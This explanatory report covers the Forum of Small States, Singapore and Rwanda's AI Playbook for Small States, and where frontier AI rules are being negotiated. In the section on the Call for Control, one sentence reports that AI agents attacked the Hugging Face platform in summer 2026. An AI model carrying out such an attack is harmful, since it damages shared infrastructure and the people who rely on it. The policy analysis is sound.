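# The Forum of Small States, its AI Playbook, and negotiations over frontier AI

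## What is the Forum of Small States, and what does its digital pillar do?

The Forum of Small States (FOSS, or the Forum) is an informal group of 108 countries at the United Nations. Singapore started it with fifteen other states in 1992 and has chaired it since. International rules for the most powerful AI systems would affect all 108 countries, but hardly any of them has a company that builds such systems. Is the Forum the right kind of body to represent their interests in negotiations over those rules?

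"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and reason across many fields. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. At a cybersecurity conference on 15 October 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that a small number of companies were developing capabilities with far-reaching effects on international security, and that governments' ability to govern the technology had not kept pace, according to The Straits Times (*Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*).

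A frontier AI regime would be a set of international rules and institutions governing how companies develop, test and release the most advanced AI models. No existing set of rules binds all the leading developers. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, said in January 2026 that global AI governance was the area where the world was least prepared, as The Straits Times reported in *S’pore to face AI challenge sooner than many other countries*.

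### Why sixteen countries started it

The Forum grew out of small countries' repeated defeats in elections to the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) and the boards of UN agencies. Chew Tai Soo, who became Singapore's ambassador to the UN in 1991, later recalled that in that year's ECOSOC ballot the big countries of each region won easily in the first round, and the small ones fought over the remaining seats. He also noticed that states outside an established group rarely got into the real negotiations, and that missions with only a few diplomats often did not know what was going on in the rest of the UN.

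Burhan Gafoor, who served at Singapore's mission when the Forum began and returned to head the mission in 2016, gave much the same explanation in a PassBlue interview, *Small Countries Are Crucial for the UN's Long-Term Survival* (2024). He said small countries had the numbers to win if they supported one another. K. Shanmugam (2012), in his *Introductory Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law* at the Forum's twentieth-anniversary conference, said that Singapore and its partners set up the Forum so that small states could back each other's candidates, and that this remained its position.

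Accounts of who founded the forum differ slightly. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Small States*, names Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde as co-founders. Shanmugam credited Chew with the leading role, working with the ambassadors of countries such as Bahrain, Barbados, Cabo Verde, Djibouti, Papua New Guinea and Uruguay. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who presided over the UN's law of the sea negotiations, also credits Chew, as Tham (2022) reported in *New book edited by Tommy Koh shows how small states punch above*. These accounts are broadly consistent if Singapore had the idea, a few ambassadors helped to promote it, and a core group of sixteen launched the forum. Singapore's then prime minister, Lee (2019), in *Welcome remarks by PM Lee Hsien Loong*, and Balakrishnan (2022), in *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Opening Remarks*, both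 give sixteen as the starting number.

After two decades, the Forum was only just "emerging from its hitherto low profile", according to Kassim (2012) of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies. By then it had grown to 105 members, with Belarus, Serbia, Hungary and Liberia the latest to join. It had 107 members by 2017 and 108 by 2022, out of 193 UN members.

### Who counts as small

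The Forum defines a small state as a country with fewer than about 10 million people when it joins. Land area does not matter, so Libya qualifies despite its size. Shanmugam presented the rule as a matter of inclusivity and said the Forum would never "graduate" a member or ask it to leave.

Some members have since grown well past ten million people. Rwanda, which put together the AI Playbook for Small States with Singapore, counted more than 13 million in its 2022 census. Zambia, the largest member, has around 20 million. Papua New Guinea has also passed ten million, according to *Samoa Diary Three* in The Round Table.

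Other organisations draw the line much lower. The Commonwealth sets it at 1.5 million people, with exceptions for five larger countries, according to The Round Table. By that measure Singapore, with six million people, is not a small state. The World Bank uses the same threshold and counts forty or fifty countries as small states. Countries that small are a minority of the General Assembly, but the Forum's members form a majority because its higher threshold admits countries such as Sweden, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates alongside Nauru and Burundi.

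### How it runs

According to Shanmugam, the Forum has no formal structure, decision-making authority or dues, and its members undertake only to attend as diligently as they can and join the discussion. The Forum has no secretariat of its own, and Singapore's mission in New York organises its work. Singapore has chaired the Forum since 1992, apparently without an election or rotation.

Members meet several times a year and often invite a guest, such as a secretary-general, a president of the General Assembly, an academic or a senior UN official, to speak and take questions. Ban Ki-moon came when he was running for secretary-general in 2006 and again when he wanted a second term in 2011, and Shanmugam noted that even countries outside the Forum came to ask for its members' votes. At a 2022 meeting that ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has described, Singapore brought in Doreen Bogdan-Martin,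 who then ran the agency's development arm, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the secretary-general's new envoy on technology, to talk about digital access.

Gafoor told PassBlue that small states' biggest difficulty in New York was time: they have too few diplomats to cover the UN's many meetings, so nobody hears from them. A regular hour-long briefing is a simple way to help small missions with part of this problem.

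The Forum also has chapters in Geneva, Vienna and London, which all host UN agencies. Singapore runs two programmes as well. Since 2015 it has invited ambassadors posted in the chapter cities on study visits to Singapore, where they meet political leaders and officials. By 2025, 147 ambassadors from 85 countries had taken part, according to the foreign ministry. Twelve came for five days in February 2024, including the ambassadors of Botswana, Fiji, Kyrgyzstan, Nauru and Senegal. The other programme, "FOSS for Good", is a package of technical training that Balakrishnan announced in September 2021 for the Forum's thirtieth anniversary. It covered topics such as recovery from Covid-19 and digital transformation, ran in the financial years 2022 and 2023, and returned for 2025 and 2026.

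Koh thinks the Forum has succeeded in its original purpose of winning elections. Tham reports that Koh cited the 2020 vote that made Singapore's Daren Tang head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, and that Ireland's ambassador to Singapore credited fellow small states with helping Ireland win its Security Council seat for 2021–22. Lee pointed out in 2019 that Forum members were chairing five of the General Assembly's six main committees that year. The ballots are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many votes the Forum moved, and the people making these claims were speaking at celebrations of small states. Still, candidates regularly come to address the Forum, which is decent evidence that they think its members' votes are worth asking for.

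### Does the Forum ever speak as one?

A negotiating bloc is a group of states that agrees on a common position before negotiations and presents it jointly. Examples include the European Union, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), and the Group of 77 and China, through which developing countries negotiate at the UN.

As Shanmugam said at the 2012 conference, "FOSS does not take common negotiating positions". Members use the meetings to explain where their own groups stand, and any consensus that results forms elsewhere. Other descriptions are looser. *Ban praises contribution of small States to global peace and development* (2012), a UN News report on the same conference, described a platform for small states to "discuss and foster common positions". Five years later, Michael Møller, head of the UN's Geneva office, told members in *25th Anniversary of the Forum of Small States (FOSS)*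 (2017) that they "may not always" take common negotiating positions, which suggests that they sometimes do. Shanmugam's account deserves more weight because he was speaking for the chair about the Forum's founding principles, and practice since then has matched his description.

The main obstacle is that the members already belong to other groups. Seventeen of the EU's twenty-seven countries sit in the Forum beside many members of the Group of 77, and these groups regularly negotiate against each other. When Charine Yong spoke for Singapore on digital technology in a General Assembly committee in October 2025, she aligned the country with the Group of 77, AOSIS and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states (*Statement by Ms Charine Yong*, 2025). At an anniversary roundtable in April 2022, Balakrishnan said, "We have different positions and interests", according to his ministry's account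 (*Visit by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan to New York*, 2022). He said members share an interest in defending the UN Charter and a strong multilateral system.

The Forum does not seem to have sponsored any resolution or draft treaty under its own name. When PassBlue asked Gafoor where the Forum had had an outsized impact, he cited the resolution that welcomed *Our Common Agenda*, the secretary-general's 2021 reform report, and led to the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. But he described its sponsors as "a group of small countries" rather than as the Forum.

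The Forum has come closest to speaking collectively through an offshoot, the Small States Group (SSG). In 2023, as governments began to negotiate the Pact for the Future, which the summit was to adopt, 55 Forum members formed the group to put forward what Singapore's foreign ministry calls middle-ground positions in a polarised negotiation. Led by Singapore, the group delivered a joint statement in December 2023 and submitted written comments on the first draft of the Pact in February 2024, according to *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024), a report that the International Peace Institute produced in partnership with Singapore.

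The group also took part in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, the Pact's annex on digital cooperation and AI. On 29 February 2024 Sarah AlAwadhi, a diplomat for the United Arab Emirates, aligned her country in those talks with both Uganda's statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China and Singapore's statement on behalf of the SSG. She then added national remarks. Her intervention illustrates how the group works, since a government can align with the SSG while still supporting its usual bloc and speaking for itself.

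Gafoor told PassBlue that even this smaller group, the SSG, was "still not a negotiating group", since each member also belonged to another one. It offered views from a cross-regional perspective. Its membership varies from one statement to the next. Lupel and colleagues count more than sixty small states in the coalition around the Pact. In July 2025, 43 countries joined the Small States Group (2025) statement on the Pact's 2028 review. Two months later, at the opening of a working group on the UN's mandates, Gafoor (2025) reported about fifty members and expected more to join later statements.

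The 2025 texts were easy for many states to sign. They call for respect for the Charter, less duplication between UN agencies, decisions based on data, and an open mind about all proposals. They mention AI once, as a tool for sorting through the UN's thousands of mandates. The SSG has not yet had to write a text on frontier AI, which would require choosing between goals that members may prioritize differently.

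Singapore's larger claims call for some caution. A few days after the summit, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan (2024), told a reception for Forum members that the Forum "did play a pivotal role" in getting the Pact adopted. But the documented work is that of the SSG, roughly half the Forum, and he was speaking to the members he was crediting.

### Digital FOSS

Digital FOSS is the Forum's pillar for digital policy. Lew Chuen Hong, then chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched it in Geneva on 24 October 2022, at a reception for the Forum's thirtieth anniversary.

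Eight months earlier, Singapore had assembled a different coalition, not limited to small states, to present a position on digital rules at a UN consultation. It spoke there for seventeen countries in a statement that its foreign ministry published as the *Joint Statement on Digital Cooperation at the Third Informal Thematic Consultations* (2022). Ten of the countries were Forum members, including Rwanda, Finland and Fiji, and the other seven were larger states such as Indonesia, Mexico and Italy.

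IMDA's web page *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)* describes the new pillar as a platform on which small states support one another's digital transformation and work together on "a common digital future". IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) calls it "a community and a movement" through which digital policy leaders exchange views on pressing problems. Balakrishnan put capacity-building first when he explained the launch to Forum members in 2024.

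IMDA, which runs Digital FOSS, is a domestic agency. It says it develops and regulates Singapore's digital economy and works to include people whom that economy might leave behind. Its counterparts abroad are digital ministries and regulators, so Digital FOSS gathers the people who write data-protection rules and buy computing power, rather than the ambassadors who follow UN business in the New York Forum. This helps a small country learn how another wrote its AI strategy. It is a less obvious way to reach a common position in New York, where the diplomats do the negotiating, though the two groups could in principle inform each other's work.

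Gafoor describes the purpose as both domestic and international. He told PassBlue that each country has to work out what to do at home, and then "what should we do at the UN?" He stressed that small countries do not have the big technology companies, and asked whether they should let those companies decide what is good for the world. In the Playbook, IMDA also says small states could amplify their collective voice abroad to shape how AI turns out. On one page, IMDA links Digital FOSS to the effort to establish a Global Digital Compact, which succeeded in September 2024, but names no later negotiation there.

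Apart from the Playbook, the best-documented activity of Digital FOSS is a closed-door meeting of ministers, ambassadors and senior officials on 30 May 2024. It took place on the Singapore island of Sentosa, at the city's annual Asia Tech x Singapore summit. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, chaired the meeting, and her ministry published the outcome as *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Digital Forum of Small States dialogue* (2024). According to Teo, participants broadly agreed that small states needed to involve companies, researchers and civil society in dealing with cybersecurity threats, cross-border data flows and new technologies. They favoured a global approach to AI that also involved these groups, with "fit-for-purpose regulations, standards and science-backed tools". They also agreed that the Compact, then under negotiation, should address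 small states' shared circumstances.

That last point is the nearest Digital FOSS has come to a joint position on an international text. But Singapore released a chair's summary, with no list of the countries that attended and no text for them to sign, so readers can't tell which governments supported which statements. Very few governments would object to the agreed points, and the summary doesn't address what frontier AI developers should have to do.

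Digital FOSS also has a Fellowship Programme and an Executive Programme, separate from the ambassadors' study visits. Its main product is the Playbook, a collection of members' experiences with AI policy. Singapore and Rwanda launched it in New York on 22 September 2024, as allAfrica reported in *Rwanda, Singapore Launch World's First Ai 'Playbook' At UN Summit*. Lupel and colleagues, writing that same month, described Digital FOSS as a way for small states to share expertise across regions and keep the digital divide between members from widening. They suggested that small states, as a mixed and cross-regional group, could also "coordinate positions on emerging technologies", but gave no example of the Forum having done so on AI.

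There is less public information about Digital FOSS after September 2024. In September 2025, the newest dated item on IMDA's page for Digital FOSS was still the ministerial of May 2024. Digital FOSS may well have kept meeting without publicity, since the ministerial itself was closed. But a frontier AI negotiation would need positions that other governments can read, and Digital FOSS has published none from 2025 or 2026 that are easy to find.

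Singapore has continued to help small states with digital policy in the meantime, with much of the visible effort going through other channels. In May 2026, its UN mission spoke at the launch of a UN Development Programme study on digital foundations in small island states (*Opening Remarks at Launch of UNDP Strategic Issues Brief*, 2026). In August, Singapore and the Commonwealth's secretariat ran a course on digital governance and the use of AI in public services. From April 2027, Singapore will offer tailored courses on AI in government under "SIDS of Change", its training package for small island developing states. Sim Ann, Singapore's second minister for foreign affairs, described the plan in early November, as reported by the Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao in *沈颖：小国规模不决定命运 应深化合作把握发展机遇*. The package is not meant for Forum members that are not small island states, such as Rwanda,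 Estonia and Laos.

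## What does the AI Playbook for Small States say, and what does it leave out?

The AI Playbook for Small States is a booklet of about forty pages in which governments describe what they have done with AI at home, interspersed with general advice from Singapore and Rwanda. It is the Forum's longest and most detailed publication on AI, so if members already agreed on what they want from rules on frontier AI, that agreement would probably appear here.

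### How Singapore and Rwanda made it

Singapore and Rwanda announced the project at the closed meeting of Digital FOSS ministers in May 2024. The New Times (2024), a Rwandan newspaper, reported that 18 member states attended, a sixth of the Forum. The document, then called the "AI Governance Playbook", was meant to cover the secure design, development, evaluation and implementation of AI systems under the constraints small states face. They expected to finish it by the end of the year.

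They finished early, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, launched the Playbook at the Summit of the Future that September. The title no longer included "governance", and most of the text was about skills, computing power and the use of AI in business and government.

Work on the playbook began well before the announcement. According to Human Resources Online's *Singapore and Rwanda launch first AI playbook for small states* (2024), consultations with members had been going on since the start of 2024. Esther Kunda, Rwanda's director general of innovation and emerging technologies, said at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) that the work started in 2023, according to the rough live captions in IGF's *Large models and small player* (2025). Both dates could be right if the two governments had the idea in 2023 and began asking members a few months later.

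As convenor, Singapore asked every member of Digital FOSS what made AI difficult for them and what help they needed. IMDA and Rwanda's ICT ministry turned the replies into thirteen "focal points" (broad topics with a few paragraphs of advice each) and added case studies from members. The Playbook does not include the questions or the replies, so readers can't tell which country asked for what.

The Playbook's acknowledgements list 24 countries and two UN bodies, the ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Adding Singapore and Rwanda brings the total to 26 countries, about a quarter of the Forum's members. Some governments may have answered without being mentioned, so 26 is a minimum, but there is no good evidence for a much higher number. allAfrica therefore overstated participation when it reported that the Playbook contained input from all 108 members. Most likely, someone confused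 asking all the members with hearing from all of them.

The 24 range from Bhutan, Lesotho, Libya, Suriname and Timor-Leste to Denmark, Finland, New Zealand and Switzerland. The case studies are less varied. Singapore, Rwanda and New Zealand supplied half of the fourteen that come from individual countries. Six of the ten countries with a case study are European, Rwanda is the only low-income one, and none are Caribbean. The United Arab Emirates, a Forum member that has had a minister for AI since 2017, is not on the list of contributors.

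### What the two sponsors wanted

Singapore's reasons were partly diplomatic. At the launch, Teo traced the project to the UN's high-level advisory board on AI, whose inclusive mix of experts had impressed her (*Minister Josephine Teo’s comments on the A Digital Future for All panel*). Singapore's chief AI officer took part in the board's work, and Singapore invited the whole board to meet the Forum. Teo said this process gave Singapore and Rwanda the opportunity to write a playbook together. Later that year, she said the aim was to help small states "jointly level up our capabilities and participate meaningfully in international discussions" (*Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at DPGA Third Annual Members Meeting*).

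Singapore also had a model to promote. In 2019 it was one of the first countries to publish an AI governance framework, and two of its three case studies in the Playbook present its own governance instruments. If other countries copy them, Singapore's companies will find familiar rules abroad. Slovakia's digital ministry made a similar commercial argument in a comment for the Playbook, saying that building consensus on AI governance lets small states "broaden interoperable markets for their businesses". *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*, by Baker McKenzie lawyers in Singapore, describes the document as one more set of "best practices" guidelines, in keeping with the Singapore government's pragmatic, pro-business stance on AI.

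Rwanda's interest was mainly economic. It adopted a national AI policy in 2023 and wants to become a regional technology hub. At the launch, officials put the potential gains from AI for Rwanda at $589 million, according to allAfrica. In May, Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, had spoken first of "enormous economic opportunities" and then of the particular difficulties of small and developing countries. Rwanda sent a delegation to Singapore that month, including officials from its identity, immigration and information-technology agencies. They looked at passport-free clearance at Changi Airport and met a Singaporean company, Crimsonlogic, about building a digital ID for Rwanda like Singapore's, The New Times reported. The Playbook was part of a wider partnership between Rwanda and Singapore, whose governments both present themselves as early adopters.

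### What members said they lacked

IMDA sorted the members' difficulties into four groups:

- money and other resources;
- small domestic markets, which rule out economies of scale and leave a country without "a significant voice in international AI development";
- access to data, at home or from abroad;
- expertise and AI talent.

The second item is both a commercial and a political problem. A company has little reason to adapt its product for a few hundred thousand customers, and a government without such companies or customers has little to bargain with. Kunda later added that some of these countries are landlocked.

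IMDA then listed three consequences. Officials need to learn how AI works and how to govern it, small companies may take up AI unevenly, and global discussion of AI norms "may not take adequate account of the views and circumstances of small states". The third is the one that matters for a frontier AI regime. It is a complaint about whose views are considered and doesn't include any view on what the norms should be, so governments that want strict controls on frontier models and governments that want none could both agree with it.

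Members asked for help getting more people and firms to use AI, governing it safely, and limiting its effects on inequality. They were starting from very different positions, so a document for all of them has to be general. Estonia's economy ministry wrote that small states often lack high-performance computing and advanced research, and recommended open-source tools that any country can reuse. Papua New Guinea was still preparing its first use of AI, in land management. Hamza Ammar Maatoq, an official at Libya's communications authority, wrote that some small countries hope to compete with the big ones while others "are still feeling their way", and asked the more advanced to share their experience with those behind.

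### The four chapters

| Chapter | Focal points | Case studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laying key building blocks | Technical professionals, training for all workers, computing power, data, sustainability | Estonia, Singapore, Rwanda, Switzerland, Denmark |
| 2. Driving AI development and use | Priority sectors, small businesses, government pilots, officials' AI skills | Mauritius, Rwanda, Finland |
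| 3. Fostering a trusted environment | Governance frameworks, testing tools, existing law, the public's digital literacy | Singapore (two), New Zealand (two), Malta |
| 4. Forging global partnerships and cooperation | None | Slovakia, plus programmes of Digital FOSS, the ITU and UNDP |

The first chapter covers what a country needs before it can do much with AI. Estonia, for example, trains a tenth of its public employees each year, and by 2030 it wants 80% of its population to have elementary AI and data skills. The Playbook advises that governments can build their own data centres for sensitive uses, such as national security, and rent computing power from cloud companies for everything else.

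Switzerland's case study offers a third option, sharing resources. In January 2024 its foreign ministry, two federal universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and international partners launched the International Computation and AI Network, or ICAIN. Through it, researchers get access to supercomputers, data, software and expert advice they could not otherwise afford, for projects that serve the UN's development goals. In return, they must publish their results and be open about their models and training data. In September 2024, the network expected to be fully operational by early 2025. ICAIN is the most concrete piece of international cooperation in the Playbook, and it directly addresses Estonia's complaint about computing. However, it is a research programme and would not let a small state inspect or influence the leading companies' models.

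The Playbook advises small states to rent from cloud companies but doesn't say what they should do if a foreign supplier or its government cuts off access, a risk governments have since begun to worry about. At the IGF in June 2025, Jeff Bullwinkel, a deputy general counsel at Microsoft, said customers now commonly ask what the company would do if a government ordered it to suspend their cloud services. Microsoft says it would fight the order, in court if necessary, and plans to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland in case it loses. The closest the Playbook comes to this problem is Finland's case study in the second chapter, in which a ministry, the public innovation fund Sitra and a consulting firm tested whether generative AI could make the drafting of laws more efficient. They used only Finnish language models, partly for "strategic autonomy", but few Forum members have models of their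 own.

The rest of the second chapter is about practical uses. Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, so nurses in call centres have to work out quickly who needs urgent care. A chatbot gives the nurse questions to ask the patient and uses the answers to help identify critical cases. A Rwandan technology-policy centre adapted the rules for this service from a governance framework for AI in healthcare, which the World Economic Forum produced in 2020 with a group led by the Japanese company Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings. Small states often get their AI rules this way, with an international group drafting them and the government fitting them to local conditions.

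The AI Playbook for Small States offers little evidence that these projects work. It credits AI with higher crop yields and lower water use in Mauritius, where the sugar-cane authority monitors fields with drones, and with better disease surveillance in Rwanda, but it gives no figures for either. Governments also wrote or approved their own case studies. Ministers can use the playbook for ideas, but they will need other sources to judge whether the projects are worth the money.

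The third chapter is the closest to frontier AI. It opens with Singapore's Model Governance Framework for Generative AI, which divides the job of making AI trustworthy into nine areas. Four belong to the life of a model:

- the data that goes in;
- development and deployment;
- reporting of incidents after release;
- testing by third parties.

The other five are accountability, security, ways of showing where content came from, research on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and use of AI for the public good. Any serious set of rules for frontier models would also have to include several of these. But the framework is national, so it leaves open the questions that an international negotiation would have to settle, such as which body receives the incident reports and what happens to a company that doesn't send them.

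Singapore also offers two free, open-source toolkits. AI Verify, for traditional AI, combines automated tests with checks on a company's processes and covers principles such as transparency and accountability. Project Moonshot, for generative AI, runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and supports red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. IMDA says the toolkits are meant to make testing cheaper for businesses. A government that uses them will learn something about how to evaluate AI, and that knowledge would help its officials in a negotiation. But a regulator examining a powerful model before release has a different job from a firm checking a product before sale. The regulator would need access that only the developer can give, or that a law or treaty can compel.

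New Zealand's two case studies illustrate the advice to start with existing law. Its privacy commissioner took the thirteen principles in the Privacy Act 2020 and explained how each applies when an organisation collects training data, trains a model or acts on a model's output. This approach is cheap and quick, and it suits a country with few lawyers to work on a new AI act. It works where the government can regulate the organisation using the AI, but it is much weaker against a company's decisions in California or Hangzhou about how to train its next model.

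The fourth chapter, on international cooperation, gives members examples but no advice, because it has no focal points. The best example is Slovakia. In 2019 it presided over the adoption of AI principles by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 drew on them the same year. Slovakia then chaired the working group that updated the principles in 2024. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both drew on the updated text, including its definition of AI. By the summer of 2024, Slovakia and India were also co-chairing the partnership between the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI.

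Slovakia, a country of five and a half million people, contributed to wording that larger powers later put into law. This is the strongest evidence in the Playbook that a small state can influence AI rules. But Slovakia did it as a member of the OECD, which most Forum members are not, and by chairing discussions rather than leading a group of small states. The OECD's principles are also voluntary, and agreement is easier when nobody has to give up a product or open a laboratory to inspectors.

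### Could diplomats negotiate from it?

The Playbook leaves out answers a government would want when preparing for talks on a frontier AI regime. It proposes no capability threshold, meaning a level of ability (in hacking or biology, for example) at which a company would have to stop, report or add safeguards. It also proposes no method of verification, which is how other countries could check that a company or a government is keeping its promises. It doesn't say who would do the checking, who would pay, or what countries that build no frontier models would get in return, and it takes no position on whether there should be a treaty.

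The Playbook discusses the dangers of AI only briefly. It mentions risks from the model itself, such as hallucination (confident false statements), bias and toxic output, and risks from how people use it, such as misinformation and cyber-attacks. These are mostly everyday problems for a government or business that uses AI. Cyber-attacks could also count as a frontier risk, but the Playbook mentions them only as an example. It doesn't mention that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of an AI system. In October 2026, Balakrishnan warned about frontier AI and international security, a subject his country's Playbook had barely covered two years earlier.

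The Playbook describes the big AI companies as suppliers and helpers that rent out computing power and support small firms in "sandboxes", where businesses can try out AI without the risks of full deployment. It doesn't address Gafoor's question about how much small countries should leave to these companies.

The wording would not help negotiators much either. Phrases such as "it may be helpful" and "one option to consider" are sensible in a guide for 108 very different governments but would be useless in a treaty. No government signed the Playbook. The editors thank the 24 countries for feedback, contributions and support, which falls well short of saying that those countries endorsed every paragraph. They call the text an initial "seed" for discussion within Digital FOSS. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), an entry in a database of technology regulation,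 classifies it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement", a more formal status than the editors claim for it.

The Playbook is meant to help governments adopt AI, so it is unfair to fault it for not setting binding terms. Most Forum members will use frontier models but never build them. The World Bank gives the same advice in its *World Development Report 2026*, which says developing countries should concentrate on using existing AI and adapting it to local needs rather than try to build frontier systems from scratch, according to KT Press' *World Bank Says Rwanda Can Use Government Spending to Build Local AI* (2026). The Bank also wants governments to use procurement rules to demand systems that they can audit and move to another supplier.

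UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a study of how eleven countries and territories deal with AI in practice, further supports this view. It concludes that many of the most important decisions happen in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates, often because civil servants have no clear guidance. If so, a small state may get more safety from a well-trained purchasing officer than from a speech at the UN. By this measure, the Playbook has too little on buying AI, since none of its thirteen focal points is about contracts.

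The defence holds for adoption, but the sponsors wanted more than that. Teo told the ministers in May 2024 that by building up one another's capacity, small states could become "a credible force in digital governance", and the Playbook expresses the same hope. The idea seems to be that governments first learn to use AI, then understand it well enough to have views, and then press those views together. The first two steps are plausible, but the Playbook doesn't explain the third. It doesn't say who would draft a common position or where members would present it, and drafting one would be hard because members want different rules for frontier AI.

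A small-state diplomat could still use parts of the Playbook. All members can share its complaint about being ignored. Singapore's framework already includes incident reporting and third-party testing, and ICAIN is a working example of what countries without supercomputers might ask for in return for their support. Turning these into demands would take new work.

### What has become of it since 2024

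Singapore and Rwanda called the Playbook a "living document" and promised to update it periodically. Its last page has a link through which members can send contributions. Two years later there is no sign of a second edition, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline for the Playbook lists only its publication in September 2024. Members may have sent in new material that Singapore has not published.

Evidence that governments use the Playbook is scarce too. The clearest case is Kunda's presentation at the IGF in Norway on 23 June 2025. She went through the four chapters for an audience that included Microsoft and Meta, then described Rwanda's own plans for data-sharing rules, training and a testing ground for innovators. *Large Models and Small Player Leveraging AI in Small States and Startups* (2025), Digital Watch's report on the session, gives Rwanda's next steps as partnerships to develop AI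 talent, and none of the commitments it lists concerns the Playbook or Digital FOSS. Commentators occasionally cite the Playbook. RSIS (2025), the international studies school in Singapore, mentioned it in July 2025 as part of Singapore's role in global AI governance, but such citations don't show that any official has changed a policy because of it.

One rough test of the Playbook's influence is whether poorer members have since written AI strategies, the most visible step it might have encouraged. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published one, but Rwanda was still the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries to have done so, according to KT Press's report on a World Bank study. Rwanda's policy predates the Playbook. This doesn't prove that the Playbook failed, because a national strategy takes money and staff that a free booklet can't supply, and a ministry might borrow an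 idea for a school course or a chatbot without writing a strategy.

Singapore has taken up AI safety with a different group. *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (Teo, 2025) reports on a closed meeting of ministers and officials from 18 countries and international organisations, held at the same Sentosa summit in May 2025, a year after the Playbook was announced. They discussed how to advance the science of AI safety, which is much closer to frontier AI than anything in the Playbook. Singapore billed the meeting as a roundtable on digital trust, not as a meeting of Digital FOSS.

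## Where are rules for frontier AI being negotiated, and who has a seat?

Governments are discussing frontier AI in about a dozen forums, none of which has published a draft treaty on how companies may build or release the most capable models. By December 2026 the discussions had produced appeals, voluntary promises, expert reports and some private understandings. Some forums admit any country that asks, while the US–China dialogue includes only those two countries.

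| Where | Who takes part | What it can decide | What a small state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nothing binding; it proposes a new institution | A voice, if it signs or attends |
| Paris Call | 6 countries, 10 companies | Voluntary commitments | A signature |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Non-binding resolutions; it can create UN bodies | A full vote |
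| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Reports on evidence | Nothing as a state; its nationals can serve |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, plus companies and others | Nothing binding | A voice |
| UN Security Council | 15 members, 5 with a veto | Binding decisions | A vote, if elected |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Whatever the two agree | Nothing |
| White House accord | The US president and 6 companies | Voluntary commitments | Nothing |
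| WAICO | 38 signatories | Cooperation on AI strategies and standards | Membership, if it joins |
| Pax Silica | 24 members in September | Cooperation on supply chains | Membership, if it joins |
| Network of AI safety institutes | A few governments with testing bodies | Shared testing methods | A voice, if it has such a body |
| European Union | 27 countries | Binding law for companies selling there | A vote, for members only |

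### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The two leaders cited the attack to explain the urgency, according to DCNews, a Romanian site relaying a Politico report. The text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland (*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026), takes up about a page and makes three requests:

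- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, test every model before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

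In its first request, the Call asks companies for "mandatory" testing, but only governments can make testing mandatory.

The third request is the most ambitious. To set standards, governments would have to agree on what counts as an adequate test. To verify the results, outsiders would probably need access to the model or the company's records. A model that reached a threshold would trigger a meeting of states. The Call leaves most of this open. It specifies no thresholds, establishes no agency and creates no compulsory testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also provides only for the institution to "convene" states. The institution's rules, once drafted, would determine whether those states could order a company to stop.

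The signatories are 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish presidency's release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026), though DCNews reports 22 signatory states. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The others lead or represent Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. About half of these countries have fewer than ten million people.

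The United States and China did not sign, so the Call lacks the two governments with direct authority over most frontier developers. Britain, France, Italy and Poland were also missing at the launch. Stubb told Politico that guardrails would be in the interest of both Washington and Beijing, and he seems to hope to bring them in later.

Stubb and Støre have different ideas about where the work should happen. Stubb personally prefers a body inside the UN modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. But he wants to keep other options open, so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it would sit under the UN. Støre would like the G7, a club of large rich economies, and the G20 under its coming British presidency to take up the subject, because he finds them more focused than the UN. The choice is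 important for small states because they would normally be voting members of a UN agency, whereas no Forum country has its own seat in the G7 or the G20.

Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting, which caleaeuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) dates to 28 October. Romania, which was not on the September list, sent its foreign minister. Attendance isn't endorsement, so the figure of 31 doesn't show how many countries have signed since.

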